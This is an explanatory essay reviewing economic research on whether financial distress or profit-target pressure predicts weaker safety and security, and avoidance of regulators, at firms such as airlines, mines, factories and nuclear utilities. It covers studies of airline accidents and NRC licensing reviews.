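# Financial pressure as a predictor of weak security and evasion of oversight in sensitive technology firms

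## Why money trouble might weaken security, and what it means to predict it

Firms that handle dangerous or sensitive technology include airlines, operators of nuclear plants, laboratories that keep live pathogens, makers of spyware and companies that train advanced artificial intelligence. All of them spend money to prevent harm, but this spending is hard to justify because when it works, nothing happens. A manager who must find savings can cut maintenance, guards or training and see nothing go wrong for years. This is a reason to suspect that a firm short of money will protect its technology badly, and that it may try to keep inspectors from finding out.

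Economists have tested this suspicion mostly with data on accidents and injuries, because firms must report those to governments. There is much less data on security, meaning protection against theft, intrusion and sabotage. Findings about safety apply to security only to the extent that both are funded from the same budget and have benefits that are slow to arrive and invisible. Those conditions seem to hold for guards and software updates, but less so for the loyalty of staff.

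If money trouble does weaken security, financial accounts could help an outsider decide which companies to check first. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that large US airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, and suggested that the aviation regulator could use this pattern to decide where to send inspectors.

"Financial pressure" here covers three kinds of money trouble. A firm is in financial distress when it cannot meet its debts or payroll, or is close to that point. Financial constraint is milder. The firm is solvent but cannot raise money for spending it would otherwise choose, such as an access-control system that would pay for itself over ten years. The third kind can arise even at a firm with plenty of cash, when managers fear missing a target for revenue, cost or funding.

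Pressure to meet profit targets deserves separate attention because it can affect firms whose accounts look excellent. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at US workplaces with their parent companies' profits. Firms that exactly met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than firms that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Magelssen (2017), in a summary for Ozel's university, put the gap at roughly 12%. The higher injury rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. A warning system based only on signs of approaching insolvency would miss these firms.

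### Three ways from weak finances to weak protection

To explain why finances might affect safety, Rose used economic models of firms that lack cash to invest, of decisions near bankruptcy, and of reputation.

The simplest reason money trouble might weaken security is that the firm is short of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety spending pays off over years, through less downtime and fewer lawsuits, and that serious accidents are too rare for a firm to show investors what a given programme prevented. A firm that must conserve cash may therefore cut safety spending even when it would eventually pay for itself. Much of the expense is also easy to overlook because it consists of working time lost to training, safety committees and machines standing idle until they are properly repaired.

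To test the idea, Cohn and Wardlaw matched US injury records for 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference within the sample), injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. They also examined three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries broadly fell after companies gained cash and rose after they lost it, especially at indebted firms. Any one of these comparisons could be misleading, but together they are stronger evidence because another explanation would have to account for all three.

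The prospect of bankruptcy gives owners a different motive to cut security, because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company has assets of $10 million and owes $12 million at the end of the year. If the owner runs it prudently, the creditors take everything and the owner gets nothing. Now suppose the owner can cancel the security programme and stake the company on a rushed product, with a one in five chance that the assets grow to $20 million and a four in five chance that they shrink to $4 million. The gamble leaves $7.2 million on average, a loss of $2.8 million, but it still benefits the owner. Success leaves the owner $8 million after the debts are paid, and failure leaves the owner with nothing, the same as prudent management would. The owner therefore gains $1.6 million on average, while the creditors' average recovery drops from $10 million to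 $5.6 million. If the company had no debts, the owner would bear the whole $2.8 million average loss and would refuse the same bet.

People harmed by an accident can end up in the same position as those creditors. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a firm that cannot pay for all the damage it might do. A firm with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm the same as one that causes $30,000. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, and *L* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. If a firm has assets *y* smaller than *L*, is liable for any accident it causes, and weighs only average gains and losses, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and so takes too little care.

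Suppose a security programme costs $500,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, twice its cost. But a firm worth $10 million can lose no more than that, so the programme saves it only $100,000 a year in expected losses, and on money alone the firm will not buy it. A firm would need to be worth $50 million to break even. Even a company with $40 million in the bank and no debts would decline, so the problem can arise without financial distress. Distress makes it worse by shrinking what the owners have at stake. Where the possible harm runs to billions, prosperous and failing firms may both fall far short of the break-even point, and their accounts will then do little to predict which of them will underspend on security.

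A negligence rule can soften this, because a firm that has taken due care owes nothing. Shavell shows that the rule preserves the incentive to take full care at lower levels of wealth, though not at the lowest. It works only if a court can establish afterwards what care the firm took.

Two studies of pollution support the liability argument. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to carry private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Premiums depended partly on a driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that environmental results among small firms improved substantially, and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records. A shortage of cash cannot explain the improvement, because the insurance cost small drillers money. Reducing liability had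 the opposite effect. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parent companies gained stronger protection from their clean-up costs through a Supreme Court decision. The paper attributes the rise mainly to lower spending on pollution control and found little sign that extra production caused it.

The last mechanism is reputation. A firm with a good name keeps its customers and may charge them more, so money spent on protection today brings in sales later. Managers who expect the firm to close within the year have less reason to spend that money, because they will not benefit from the later sales. This argument has two weaknesses. First, customers must be able to judge the protection they are paying for, and buyers of a sensitive technology often cannot. Second, failing firms do not always close. Rose (1987),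 in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, an earlier working paper, observed that failing airlines tended to merge or find a buyer, and that a run of accidents would lower the sale price.

Rose's later airline data fit all three mechanisms and could not distinguish between them. The right remedy depends on the mechanism. A loan reserved for maintenance helps a firm that lacks cash, while an owner who takes risks with other people's money needs compulsory insurance or closer supervision.

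The same reasoning extends to evasion of oversight, meaning any attempt to delay, mislead or avoid an inspector, regulator or internal reviewer, or to move out of their reach. Rose notes that compliance depends on its cost, the chance that the regulator detects a violation, and the penalty. A two-week shutdown that a rich firm can absorb might put a firm that relies on each payment out of business, so the poorer firm has more to gain from delaying the regulator. A fine larger than the poorer firm's assets also deters it no more than a fine equal to them. This is an inference from theory, and concealment is hard to measure. Rose warns that if financially weak airlines report fewer minor incidents, the records will make them look safer than they are.

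### Pressures in the other direction

Lenders also know that distressed firms may gamble, and they can act to prevent it. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, conditions such as a minimum ratio of earnings to interest, and a breach gives the lender power to intervene. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that firms approaching distress made their investments less risky, with the largest reductions at firms that had bank loans with tight covenants. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019), in *In the Path of the Storm*, used hurricane strikes as sudden shocks to industrial firms. Moderately distressed firms responded by investing in risky, low-value lines of business, but highly distressed firms did not, because they had breached covenants and their creditors had taken control. Chen and Duchin describe the evidence on such gambling as mixed, and find that distressed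 firms take the extra risk through financial assets that look like cash reserves. If Aretz and colleagues are right, the danger of gambling peaks at moderate distress, so a warning sign that ranked firms by closeness to failure would put the wrong ones at the top.

However, lenders monitor firms to protect their loans, which does not necessarily protect safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened after creditors intervened over broken covenants, and attributes this to the cost-cutting they imposed. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a bank that vetoes a reckless acquisition to protect repayment may also press for a smaller maintenance budget.

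Other people may discourage a struggling firm from cutting safety. Rose noted in 1987 that airlines' insurers can raise premiums, and that pilots and flight attendants are likely to resist such cuts or want higher pay for the risk. Regulators may also inspect a struggling firm more often, which should prevent some lapses but also uncovers others that would have gone unnoticed. A count of recorded violations can therefore overstate or understate the effect of money trouble.

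*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* examines exceptions to the judgment-proof argument, in which injurers who cannot pay in full are more careful than they should be. This can happen when precaution costs cash, because victims cannot claim money the injurer has already spent on locks. The paper rules out this effect for precautions that only limit the size of the harm.

Prosperity can also make firms less safe, because an hour of training takes a worker away from more valuable production when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) measured this in American metal mines, which sell at world prices that no single mine controls. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety rules. Extra cash without a higher price for the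 mine's own metal had the opposite effect. Many of the mines had sister mines that produced other metals under the same owner. When a sister mine's metal rose in price, the owner had more cash to share, but an hour of production at the first mine was worth no more than before. Injuries at the first mine then fell, which is consistent with the idea that poorer firms are more dangerous.

A boom brings cash, which helps, and a rush to produce, which hurts. In the mines, the rush had the larger effect. A fast-growing technology company may be in a similar position, with money to spend on security but no time to spend it well. It also has more worth stealing, which makes it a bigger target.

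### Prediction and cause

Poor management can cause both financial losses and security lapses, even if the losses have no effect on security. Managers who lose track of costs may also lose track of keys and passwords. Cohn and Wardlaw list other ways the link could arise. Firms with heavy machinery can borrow more against it, and the machinery also injures people. Fast growth uses up cash and fills the workplace with inexperienced staff. Causation can also run in reverse, when a lapse or the cost of compliance causes the money trouble. For example, an accident brings lawsuits and repairs that make the next accounts look bad, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the money trouble came first.

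Timing helps address reverse causation. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries followed high debt in the two preceding years and had no relation to debt in the same year or later. If injuries caused debt, the debt would come after them. To account for bad management, which could cause both debt and injuries, researchers compare each workplace with itself over time. This removes any permanent difference between well-run and badly run workplaces. Injuries were still linked to debt in that comparison but no longer to ordinary cash flow, which suggests that some of what looks like an effect of having little money is really a difference between kinds of firm. The method does not remove the effect of a change of management that ruins both finances and security in the same year.

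Whether financial pressure causes weak security or only predicts it matters more for some decisions than others. An inspector choosing which site to visit needs only prediction. If bad managers cause both financial losses and security lapses, the inspector can still use the losses to find the right site. A government considering a rescue loan needs to know whether financial pressure causes the lapses, because a loan will not fix bad management. A real cause can also be a poor predictor if its effect is small or if lenders and regulators usually offset it.

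The base rate, or how often the outcome occurs among all firms, limits both kinds of prediction. In an invented population of 1,000 firms, 200 are in financial distress, 20 (2%) have a serious security lapse in a given year, and distress doubles the risk. If the healthy firms' rate is *r*, then 800*r* + 200 × 2*r* = 20, so *r* is about 1.7% and the distressed firms' rate is about 3.3%.

| | Firms | Lapses in a year | No lapse | Rate |
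|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 200 | about 7 | about 193 | 3.3% |
| Not distressed | 800 | about 13 | about 787 | 1.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

A regulator who treats distress as a red flag will catch a third of the lapses, but 193 of the 200 firms it flags will have done nothing seriously wrong that year. The flag still has some value, because inspecting the 200 distressed firms would reach about 7 of the firms with lapses, while inspecting 200 firms at random would reach about 4. That may justify changing the inspection schedule, but it could hardly justify withdrawing a licence. Even if distress multiplied the risk by ten, 93% of the flagged firms would still have no serious lapse that year, although the flag would catch 14 of the 20 lapses. Debt is just as limited as a warning sign in individual employees.

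The small number of lapses also makes the link hard to detect. If distress had no effect, seven or more of the 20 lapses would still occur at distressed firms by chance in about one year out of eleven. A researcher with a single year of data could not tell a doubled risk from chance. Serious lapses at real nuclear plants or laboratories are far rarer than 20 a year.

That scarcity pushes people towards case studies, which make it easy to select on the outcome. An investigator picks firms because they had a security lapse, looks into their finances, and finds trouble. In the invented population, the investigator would open 20 files and find 7 distressed firms. Whether 7 is a lot depends on how common distress is among firms in general, and the 20 files do not contain that number. If the investigator then wrote up only the cases where money seemed to explain the lapse, the 13 lapses at healthy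 firms would drop out as well. To guard against error within a single case, an investigator can establish what the finances were, whether the trouble began before the lapse, who was watching at the time, and what else could explain the result. Even a case study that establishes all of this leaves out the 193 distressed firms that had no lapse, and without them nobody can say how well distress predicts lapses.

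## Airlines: accident records set against company accounts

Case studies leave out the distressed firms that had no lapse, but the records of US airlines include them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, records accidents at both profitable and unprofitable airlines. An accident is any event between boarding and disembarking that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Rose points out that accidents are hard to conceal. Even privately owned airlines have to disclose their financial results, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, inspects all airlines. A researcher can therefore count how often an airline lost money and then had no accident.

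Accidents are rare, which makes small effects hard to detect. The average airline in Rose's data had 1.35 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years.

### Thirty years of accidents at 35 airlines

Rose collected records for 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, covering roughly 980 accidents. Rose measured financial health by operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. An airline that takes in $100 million and spends $95 million on operations has a margin of 5%.

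The method treats accidents as random events that some circumstances make more frequent. If an airline makes *D* thousand flights in a year, then

*expected accidents = D × exp(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)*

The actual number of accidents varies around this average according to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The exponential function, exp, keeps the predicted rate above zero and makes *b* easy to interpret, because one extra percentage point of margin changes the accident rate by about *b* per cent.

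The other factors include average flight length, the airline's accumulated experience, its share of international flights, and whether it was an Alaskan carrier. Alaskan carriers had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, so leaving this factor out could have distorted the result. A separate term for each calendar year accounts for changes in technology and regulation that affected every airline.

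Rose's estimate of *b* was −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate the following year. Applied to the early-1980s average of 3.42 accidents per million departures, that reduction gives a rate of 3.17. An airline making 100,000 flights a year would have an accident about every 2.9 years at the higher rate and every 3.2 years at the lower one, a difference too small to detect from one airline's record.

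The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved it) of 0.537. At the 95% level, the data are compatible with anything from a 15% reduction to a very slight increase. The case would be weak on this figure alone, but it is stronger when Rose compares each airline only with itself.

Rose compared each airline's margin and accidents with its own long-run averages. This method, known as carrier fixed effects, removes permanent differences between airlines, much as Cohn and Wardlaw removed those between workplaces. The estimated link between profit and safety then became larger and more precise. If the link had come from a few airlines that were always badly run, it should have shrunk or vanished.

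A temporary upheaval could still mislead, such as a bitter strike that reduces profits one year and leaves the airline with inexperienced crews the next. Reverse causation is less of a worry, because the previous year's margin cannot include the cost of this year's accident. But if accidents came in streaks, an accident last year could have reduced last year's profits and also made another accident likely this year. Rose found only a slight tendency for one year's excess of accidents to carry over into the next. Savage, a transport economist, still cautions in the review *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that the direction of cause is not always clear, and notes that a careless airline may go several years without a visibly higher crash rate. A one-year delay may therefore miss part of the damage, but Rose's data could not reliably identify slower effects.

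The estimated effect differed greatly by airline size. Among airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, the same 7.6-point rise in margin was associated with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Among the six largest, with more than 225,000 flights a year, Rose found no clear effect. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, and the FAA may supervise them more closely. However, the accident data are too limited to rule out an equal effect at airlines of all sizes. The "small" airlines were small only by comparison, because Rose had to leave out commuter airlines and most regional ones.

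To get more data, Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no death, serious injury or substantial damage, such as two aircraft passing too close together. In 1981–86 there were 87 incidents per million departures, compared with about three accidents. With this larger sample, Rose could reject the hypothesis that profit matters equally at airlines of all sizes. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents.

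Airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report, so part of this pattern may come from reporting. International flights had only 1% to 5% of the incidents that Rose would have expected on similar domestic flights, probably in part because airlines did not report them all. If struggling airlines also underreport, the true effect at small airlines is larger than Rose's estimate. Reporting could also explain the odd result at large airlines, if the profitable ones report more carefully. Closer inspection of struggling airlines would instead make the estimate too high, because some incident records come from the FAA.

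Small airlines with more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) had more reported incidents, as did small airlines whose profits covered their interest payments more comfortably. These results fit poorly with the idea that airlines cut corners because they are short of cash, and Rose found them difficult to interpret. Operating margin tended to explain more of the variation in incidents than either measure, so it is the better warning sign, but why it predicts incidents remains unclear.

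### Why other studies disagree

Earlier researchers had found little connection between profits and accidents. In a 1986 study of eleven major US airlines in the 1960s, Devra Golbe found no significant relation, and her estimate associated higher profits with more accidents. Rose attributes such results to small samples. At the average rate in Rose's data, eleven airlines would have about 60 accidents in four years. If Rose's estimate is right, the less profitable half would have about 32 and the more profitable half about 28. Chance alone would often produce a bigger gap, so Golbe's result is only weak evidence against Rose's.

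Later studies mostly support Rose's findings. In *Financial health and airline safety*, Noronha and Singal (2004) used bond ratings, which are agencies' grades of how likely a company is to repay its debt. Airlines rated one full letter grade higher were 10% less likely to have a mishap. A rating comes closer to measuring financial distress than one year's profit does, because it reflects what the airline owes. According to Savage, Raghavan and Rhoades studied 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002 and found results very similar to Rose's, including no clear effect at major airlines.

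*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) covered 372 airlines in 70 countries and again found fewer accidents at profitable ones. Airlines with qualified directors and stable leadership also had fewer accidents, so good management may account for some of the link. Any comparison between countries has to separate the effect of finances from national differences in safety, which can be far larger than any effect Rose measured. Savage quotes Arnold Barnett's estimates that the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 800,000 on those from the least safe group of developing countries.

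Canadian results are harder to reconcile with the idea that financial pressure makes airlines less safe. Dionne and colleagues, whose work Savage also reviews, examined 120 airlines between 1976 and 1987. Among the smaller ones, higher margins went with more accidents. Small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, so a high margin may sometimes reflect maintenance cuts that raise short-term profit but make accidents more likely. Among small airlines that were still solvent, those with more debt were safer, but airlines that owed more than they owned had worse safety records.

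Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, thought earlier researchers had erred by looking for a linear relationship between financial performance and accidents. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents in total. BYU News reported that accident risk was highest at airlines performing very close to their financial targets, and fell by 7% for every 10% that performance was above or below target. The target seems to be based on the airline's own recent results, since Madsen describes the safest airlines as those doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. A second test on 5,829 incidents showed the same pattern.

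Madsen drew on the behavioural theory of the firm, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). In this theory, managers judge results against a target and adjust the risks they take accordingly. An airline just short of its target might reach it by postponing some repairs. An airline far above the target has no need to, and one far below would miss it anyway. Madsen does not think managers make this trade-off consciously. The pattern resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries were more common at firms that only just met profit forecasts.

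It could also explain why earlier studies disagreed. This simplified version of Madsen's result sets the accident rate at the target to 100.

| Profit compared with target | 20% below | 10% below | On target | 10% above | 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident rate | 86 | 93 | 100 | 93 | 86 |

A researcher whose airlines are mostly on or above target will conclude that profit improves safety, as Rose did. One whose airlines are mostly on or below target will conclude the opposite, as Dionne and colleagues did, and an even mixture will show no relation, as in Golbe's study.

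Noronha and Singal's result is compatible with Madsen's because having weak finances is different from missing a target. An airline that has lost money at the same rate for five years will have a poor credit rating, but it is performing as well as it did in the recent past. An airline whose margin drops from 12% to 4% is far below its target but may be in no danger of default. The airline with steady losses could therefore be relatively dangerous, and the one with the falling margin relatively safe.

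Rose's results are hard to reconcile with Madsen's. Rose's fixed effects compare an airline with its own average, which is close to what Madsen did, yet Rose found more accidents after worse years. Both can be right if severe shortfalls were too uncommon before 1986 to affect Rose's overall estimate, or if airlines or their regulators behaved differently afterwards. Otherwise the two disagree about the airlines that matter most here, those whose finances have just collapsed. These airlines are safer than average in Madsen's figures, but Canadian airlines with debts larger than their assets had poor safety records, which suggests the opposite.

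More data on such airlines will accumulate slowly because they tend to stop flying. Spirit, a US low-cost airline, filed for bankruptcy in 2024 and again in August 2025 (Jordan, *Spirit Airlines faces uncertainty as federal officials monitor a possible industry shakeup*). Its last passenger flight landed on 2 May 2026, according to *Listen* (2026), a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing. A study built like Rose's would match Spirit's 2025 accounts with only four months of flights in 2026, too few to assess its safety.

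### Fuel prices and the wider economy

None of these comparisons rules out that something unmeasured damaged both an airline's finances and its safety. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, addressed this by studying pressures that come from outside the airline, such as the price of jet fuel. Fuel makes up 20% to 30% of an airline's operating costs, and neither bad management nor an accident can raise its market price.

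Stamolampros compared the number of accidents and serious incidents at US commercial airlines in each month from 1990 to 2014 with economic conditions three months earlier. Accidents became more frequent after rises in fuel prices, short-term interest rates and expected stock market volatility. A 10% rise in fuel prices preceded an 8% to 9% increase in accidents. At the typical rate of five accidents a month, that is almost one more every two months.

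This effect is suspiciously large. If fuel makes up a quarter of costs and fares stay the same, a 10% rise in fuel prices takes about 2.5 percentage points off an airline's margin. On Rose's average estimate, that loss should increase accidents by about 2.4%. The fuel result also loses statistical significance with delays other than the three months Stamolampros chose. The results for interest rates and market volatility remained significant with other delays, so they deserve more weight.

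Stamolampros then examined whether managers' decisions or strain on employees explained the extra accidents, using workplace safety violations per government inspection as a proxy for managers' decisions and employees' ratings of their airlines on the website Glassdoor as a proxy for strain. Violations rose after increases in fuel prices and interest rates, and the violations that those increases predicted were associated with more accidents. Employee ratings had no clear relation to accidents. Stamolampros concludes that managers' decisions are the more likely explanation.

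That conclusion is less certain than the link. The ratings covered only 80 months, against 286 for the violations, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of strain. The method also assumes that fuel prices affect accidents only through the kind of decision that produces workplace violations. But Stamolampros mentions that airlines may also carry smaller fuel reserves when fuel is expensive, which would leave pilots fewer alternative routes.

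### Factories and workplace inspections

Violations can reveal what a company neglected before anyone was hurt. In *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, Golbe and Filer analysed 5,492 inspections at 793 US plants in thirteen industries between 1972 and 1987. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, classes a violation as serious if it poses a significant and immediate threat to workers. Companies with higher operating margins had fewer serious violations in every industry for which Golbe and Filer could produce an estimate. About 59% of the inspections followed complaints, mostly from workers, but leaving those out did not change the result.

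More surprisingly, Golbe and Filer found that companies with more debt generally had fewer serious violations, especially when their margins were low. Cohn and Wardlaw later found that injuries rose after companies took on more debt. Golbe and Filer offer a reason why both could be true. OSHA's safety rules mostly specify machinery and procedures, and an indebted company may prefer to spend on equipment that its lenders can inspect and seize. If it pays for new machine guards by cutting training or speeding up the work, it will have fewer violations but more injuries. An inspector who checks only for compliance would then mistakenly think the plant had become safer.

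The debt result is fragile, however, because it appears only after Golbe and Filer adjust for unmeasured differences between plants. Without that adjustment, more debt is associated with more violations. Their sample also contains few companies in distress. Only about 3% of the inspections, roughly 165, took place at companies with negative operating margins.

Researchers disagree about whether lower spending explains airline accidents. Golbe and Filer cite a study by Talley and Bossert that found profitability was related to maintenance spending, but maintenance spending had no significant relation to accidents. Dionne and colleagues found a relation between maintenance spending and accidents, but only at smaller airlines. Total maintenance spending may be too crude a measure, because an airline with an ageing fleet has to spend more to stay as safe as its rivals.

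### How the regulator treats airlines in financial trouble

The FAA has long treated money trouble as a reason to inspect more. In 2003 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General noted that the FAA had special procedures for increasing surveillance of airlines in financial distress, and announced an audit of whether they were effective. Fox News' *FAA Challenges Increase With Airline Bankruptcies*, published the year United and US Airways declared bankruptcy, listed labour unrest, financial problems and rapid growth among the reasons for extra supervision. Rapid growth belongs on that list if airlines resemble the metal mines that Charles and colleagues studied, where injuries rose when business was good.

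Different offices hold the financial and the safety information. A division of the Transportation Department reviews airlines' fitness, while the FAA's Flight Standards staff oversee their operations. NTSB members once had enough doubts about the oversight of distressed airlines to request a separate report on it. NTSB staff had to consult both offices to prepare the report.

Inspectors may also notice a warning sign and dismiss it. Before the regional airline Republic went bankrupt, its FAA inspectors knew that its share price had fallen sharply and that a pilot shortage had forced it to cut flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the inspectors had not thought these problems increased the risk. For the same reason, they made no dramatic changes to their surveillance even after the bankruptcy.

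The studies have conflicting implications for where the FAA should send its inspectors. Rose's results support focusing on small airlines with falling profits, while Stamolampros recommends tighter checks across the industry when fuel prices rise. Madsen suggests concentrating on airlines close to their financial goals, which could mean taking inspectors away from those in the worst financial trouble. That would be risky if those airlines looked safe in Madsen's data partly because the FAA was already watching them more closely. To find out, a researcher would need the number of inspections each airline received, as well as its profits and accidents.

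## Nuclear licensing: a regulator tests whether finances predict safety

The Federal Aviation Administration can send more inspectors when an airline has money trouble. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, also reviews a company's finances years before there is a plant to inspect. Since 1956, the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, have required companies that want to build a plant to show that they can pay for it. The NRC has tried several times to drop or loosen this requirement, and each attempt has raised the question of whether a company's finances predict how safely it will run a reactor.

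The NRC commissioned *Financial Qualifications Review of Applicants for Nuclear Power Plant Construction Permits* from Hendrickson, Mullen and Carr and published it in 1988. The study traces the financial qualifications requirement to members of Congress who feared that a company short of money would take shortcuts in construction. It adds that a utility in poor financial shape when it applies may still be so once the plant is running, and may then neglect the plant. But even a poor utility might be careful, the study says, because if safety problems force a plant to close, its owner has to pay for repairs and replacement electricity, and may not be able to pass all of the cost on to customers.

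### What an applicant has to show

The NRC's *Financial Qualifications for Reactor Licensing Rulemaking* (2016) describes the rules in force that year. An applicant for a construction permit must have the money to build the plant or "reasonable assurance" of obtaining it. The applicant must estimate the cost of the plant and its first load of fuel, name the sources of the money, and submit its latest accounts. A company formed to build a single plant has no financial history, so it must describe the finances of its owners and lenders.

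The rules for an operating licence depend on how the company sells its electricity. A state commission usually sets prices for a regulated utility that are meant to cover its costs, including the cost of running a reactor safely. The NRC therefore presumes that such a utility can afford to operate its plant and does not review its finances at this stage.

A merchant plant sells electricity at market prices. If the price falls below its costs, no state commission will raise it, and the owner must cover the loss from other funds. A merchant applicant must estimate its operating costs for the first five years and show how it will cover them, using evidence such as price forecasts and long-term sales contracts. An investment-grade credit rating from two agencies is enough to pass. Without one, the NRC may ask whether the applicant has enough cash to pay its fixed costs through a six-month shutdown.

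The presumption in favour of utilities concerns their ability to pay, not their willingness to spend. In 2016 the NRC said it knew of no evidence that utilities with guaranteed income were more likely than merchant plants to spend money on safety.

### The dispute from 1978 to 1986

The dispute arose from the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Its lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, applied for construction permits in 1973. Ten expert witnesses testified at the hearings on its finances, which lasted six days and produced more than 1,300 pages of transcript. An appeal board upheld the permits by two votes to one. The dissenting member argued that the applicants had not shown they could afford to build the plant safely. In January 1978 the Commission sided with the majority, explaining that "reasonable assurance" did not mean near certainty that an applicant would never run short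 of money. But it also told its staff to re-examine the whole requirement.

The staff reported in 1979 that they had found no direct correlation between financial reviews before licensing and safety during construction or operation. They proposed a much simpler test, which a utility would pass if either it or a regulator set its rates, and if its long-term debt was rated A or higher.

In 1982 the Commission went further and dropped the review for all electric utilities, at both the construction and operating stages. It argued that utilities could recover the cost of safety through their rates, and that its own inspections would protect the public. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the rule in February 1984 because the Commission had not shown a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

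The NRC replaced it that September with a narrower rule, which restored the review for construction permits but not for utilities' operating licences. The NRC argued that rate setting would provide enough money for safe operation, and mentioned only in passing that nobody had proved a link between financial review and safety. The same court upheld this rule in July 1986. Because the rule relied on a claim about utilities' income, it left open whether a utility that did run short of money would operate its plant less safely.

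Two consultancies had studied that question in 1984, and a law firm submitted their reports to the NRC to support its comments on the new rule. Both reports compared a utility's finances with its conduct in the same year. National Economic Research Associates found no significant link between financial strength and spending on nuclear operations and maintenance. But Hendrickson and colleagues point out that spending is not the same as safety, and that plants with larger maintenance budgets did not seem to get better safety scores. Studies of airlines have had the same problem.

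The other consultancy, Cygna Energy Services, compared violations found per day of inspection between 1977 and 1982 with utilities' bond ratings and earnings per share, and found no correlation. Most of the utilities had one of three adjacent bond ratings for the whole period, so many were tied, which Cygna seems not to have allowed for. When Hendrickson and colleagues corrected the 1977 result for ties, the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.19, which was still too small to rule out chance.

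### The study the NRC commissioned

Hendrickson and colleagues tested the review by checking whether a utility's finances in the year it received its construction permit predicted the plant's later safety. They studied more than 80 reactors belonging to more than 40 investor-owned utilities. If a plant had several owners, they used the largest owner's accounts.

Hendrickson and colleagues measured safety mainly by the NRC's own grades. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, NRC staff began to assess each plant every 12 to 18 months, grading it 1 (high performance), 2 (satisfactory) or 3 (minimally acceptable) in each of several areas. Hendrickson and colleagues averaged the grades for operations, maintenance, equipment testing and quality programmes from 1979 to 1986. They used a long average because a single figure for a utility's finances at the time of the permit cannot explain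 why a plant's performance changes from year to year. Plants with poor grades also tended to have more recorded violations, which suggests that the grades reflected real differences in performance.

The table shows how each financial measure correlated with the safety grade. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Higher grades mean worse safety, so if weak finances led to poor safety, strong bond ratings should go with low grades and heavy debts with high grades.

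| Financial measure in the permit year | Sign expected if weak finances harm safety | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|
| Bond rating | Negative | 0.05 |
| Interest coverage (pre-tax operating income divided by interest) | Negative | 0.00 |
| Long-term debt divided by the value of the utility's plant | Positive | −0.17 |
| Long-term debt divided by shareholders' equity | Positive | 0.04 |
| Return on equity | Negative | 0.05 |

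None of these was statistically significant, and the largest had the wrong sign. Hendrickson and colleagues also found no link between finances and safety when they compared utilities by their rank within the industry and allowed for the age, size and type of each plant.

The result is good evidence that the review as practised did not sort safe applicants from unsafe ones, but much weaker evidence about companies in distress, because the data contained hardly any. The NRC and its predecessor had reviewed more than 200 licence applications from utilities and had never found a utility financially unqualified. No utility in the study had a bond rating below Ba, the middle of Moody's nine-grade scale, when it received its permit. Hendrickson and colleagues acknowledge that their study provides little evidence about weaker utilities, though they doubt that such a utility could raise $5 billion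 for a reactor.

The study was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. It treated most sites with several reactors as one data point, which left roughly 60 data points. With that number, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three.

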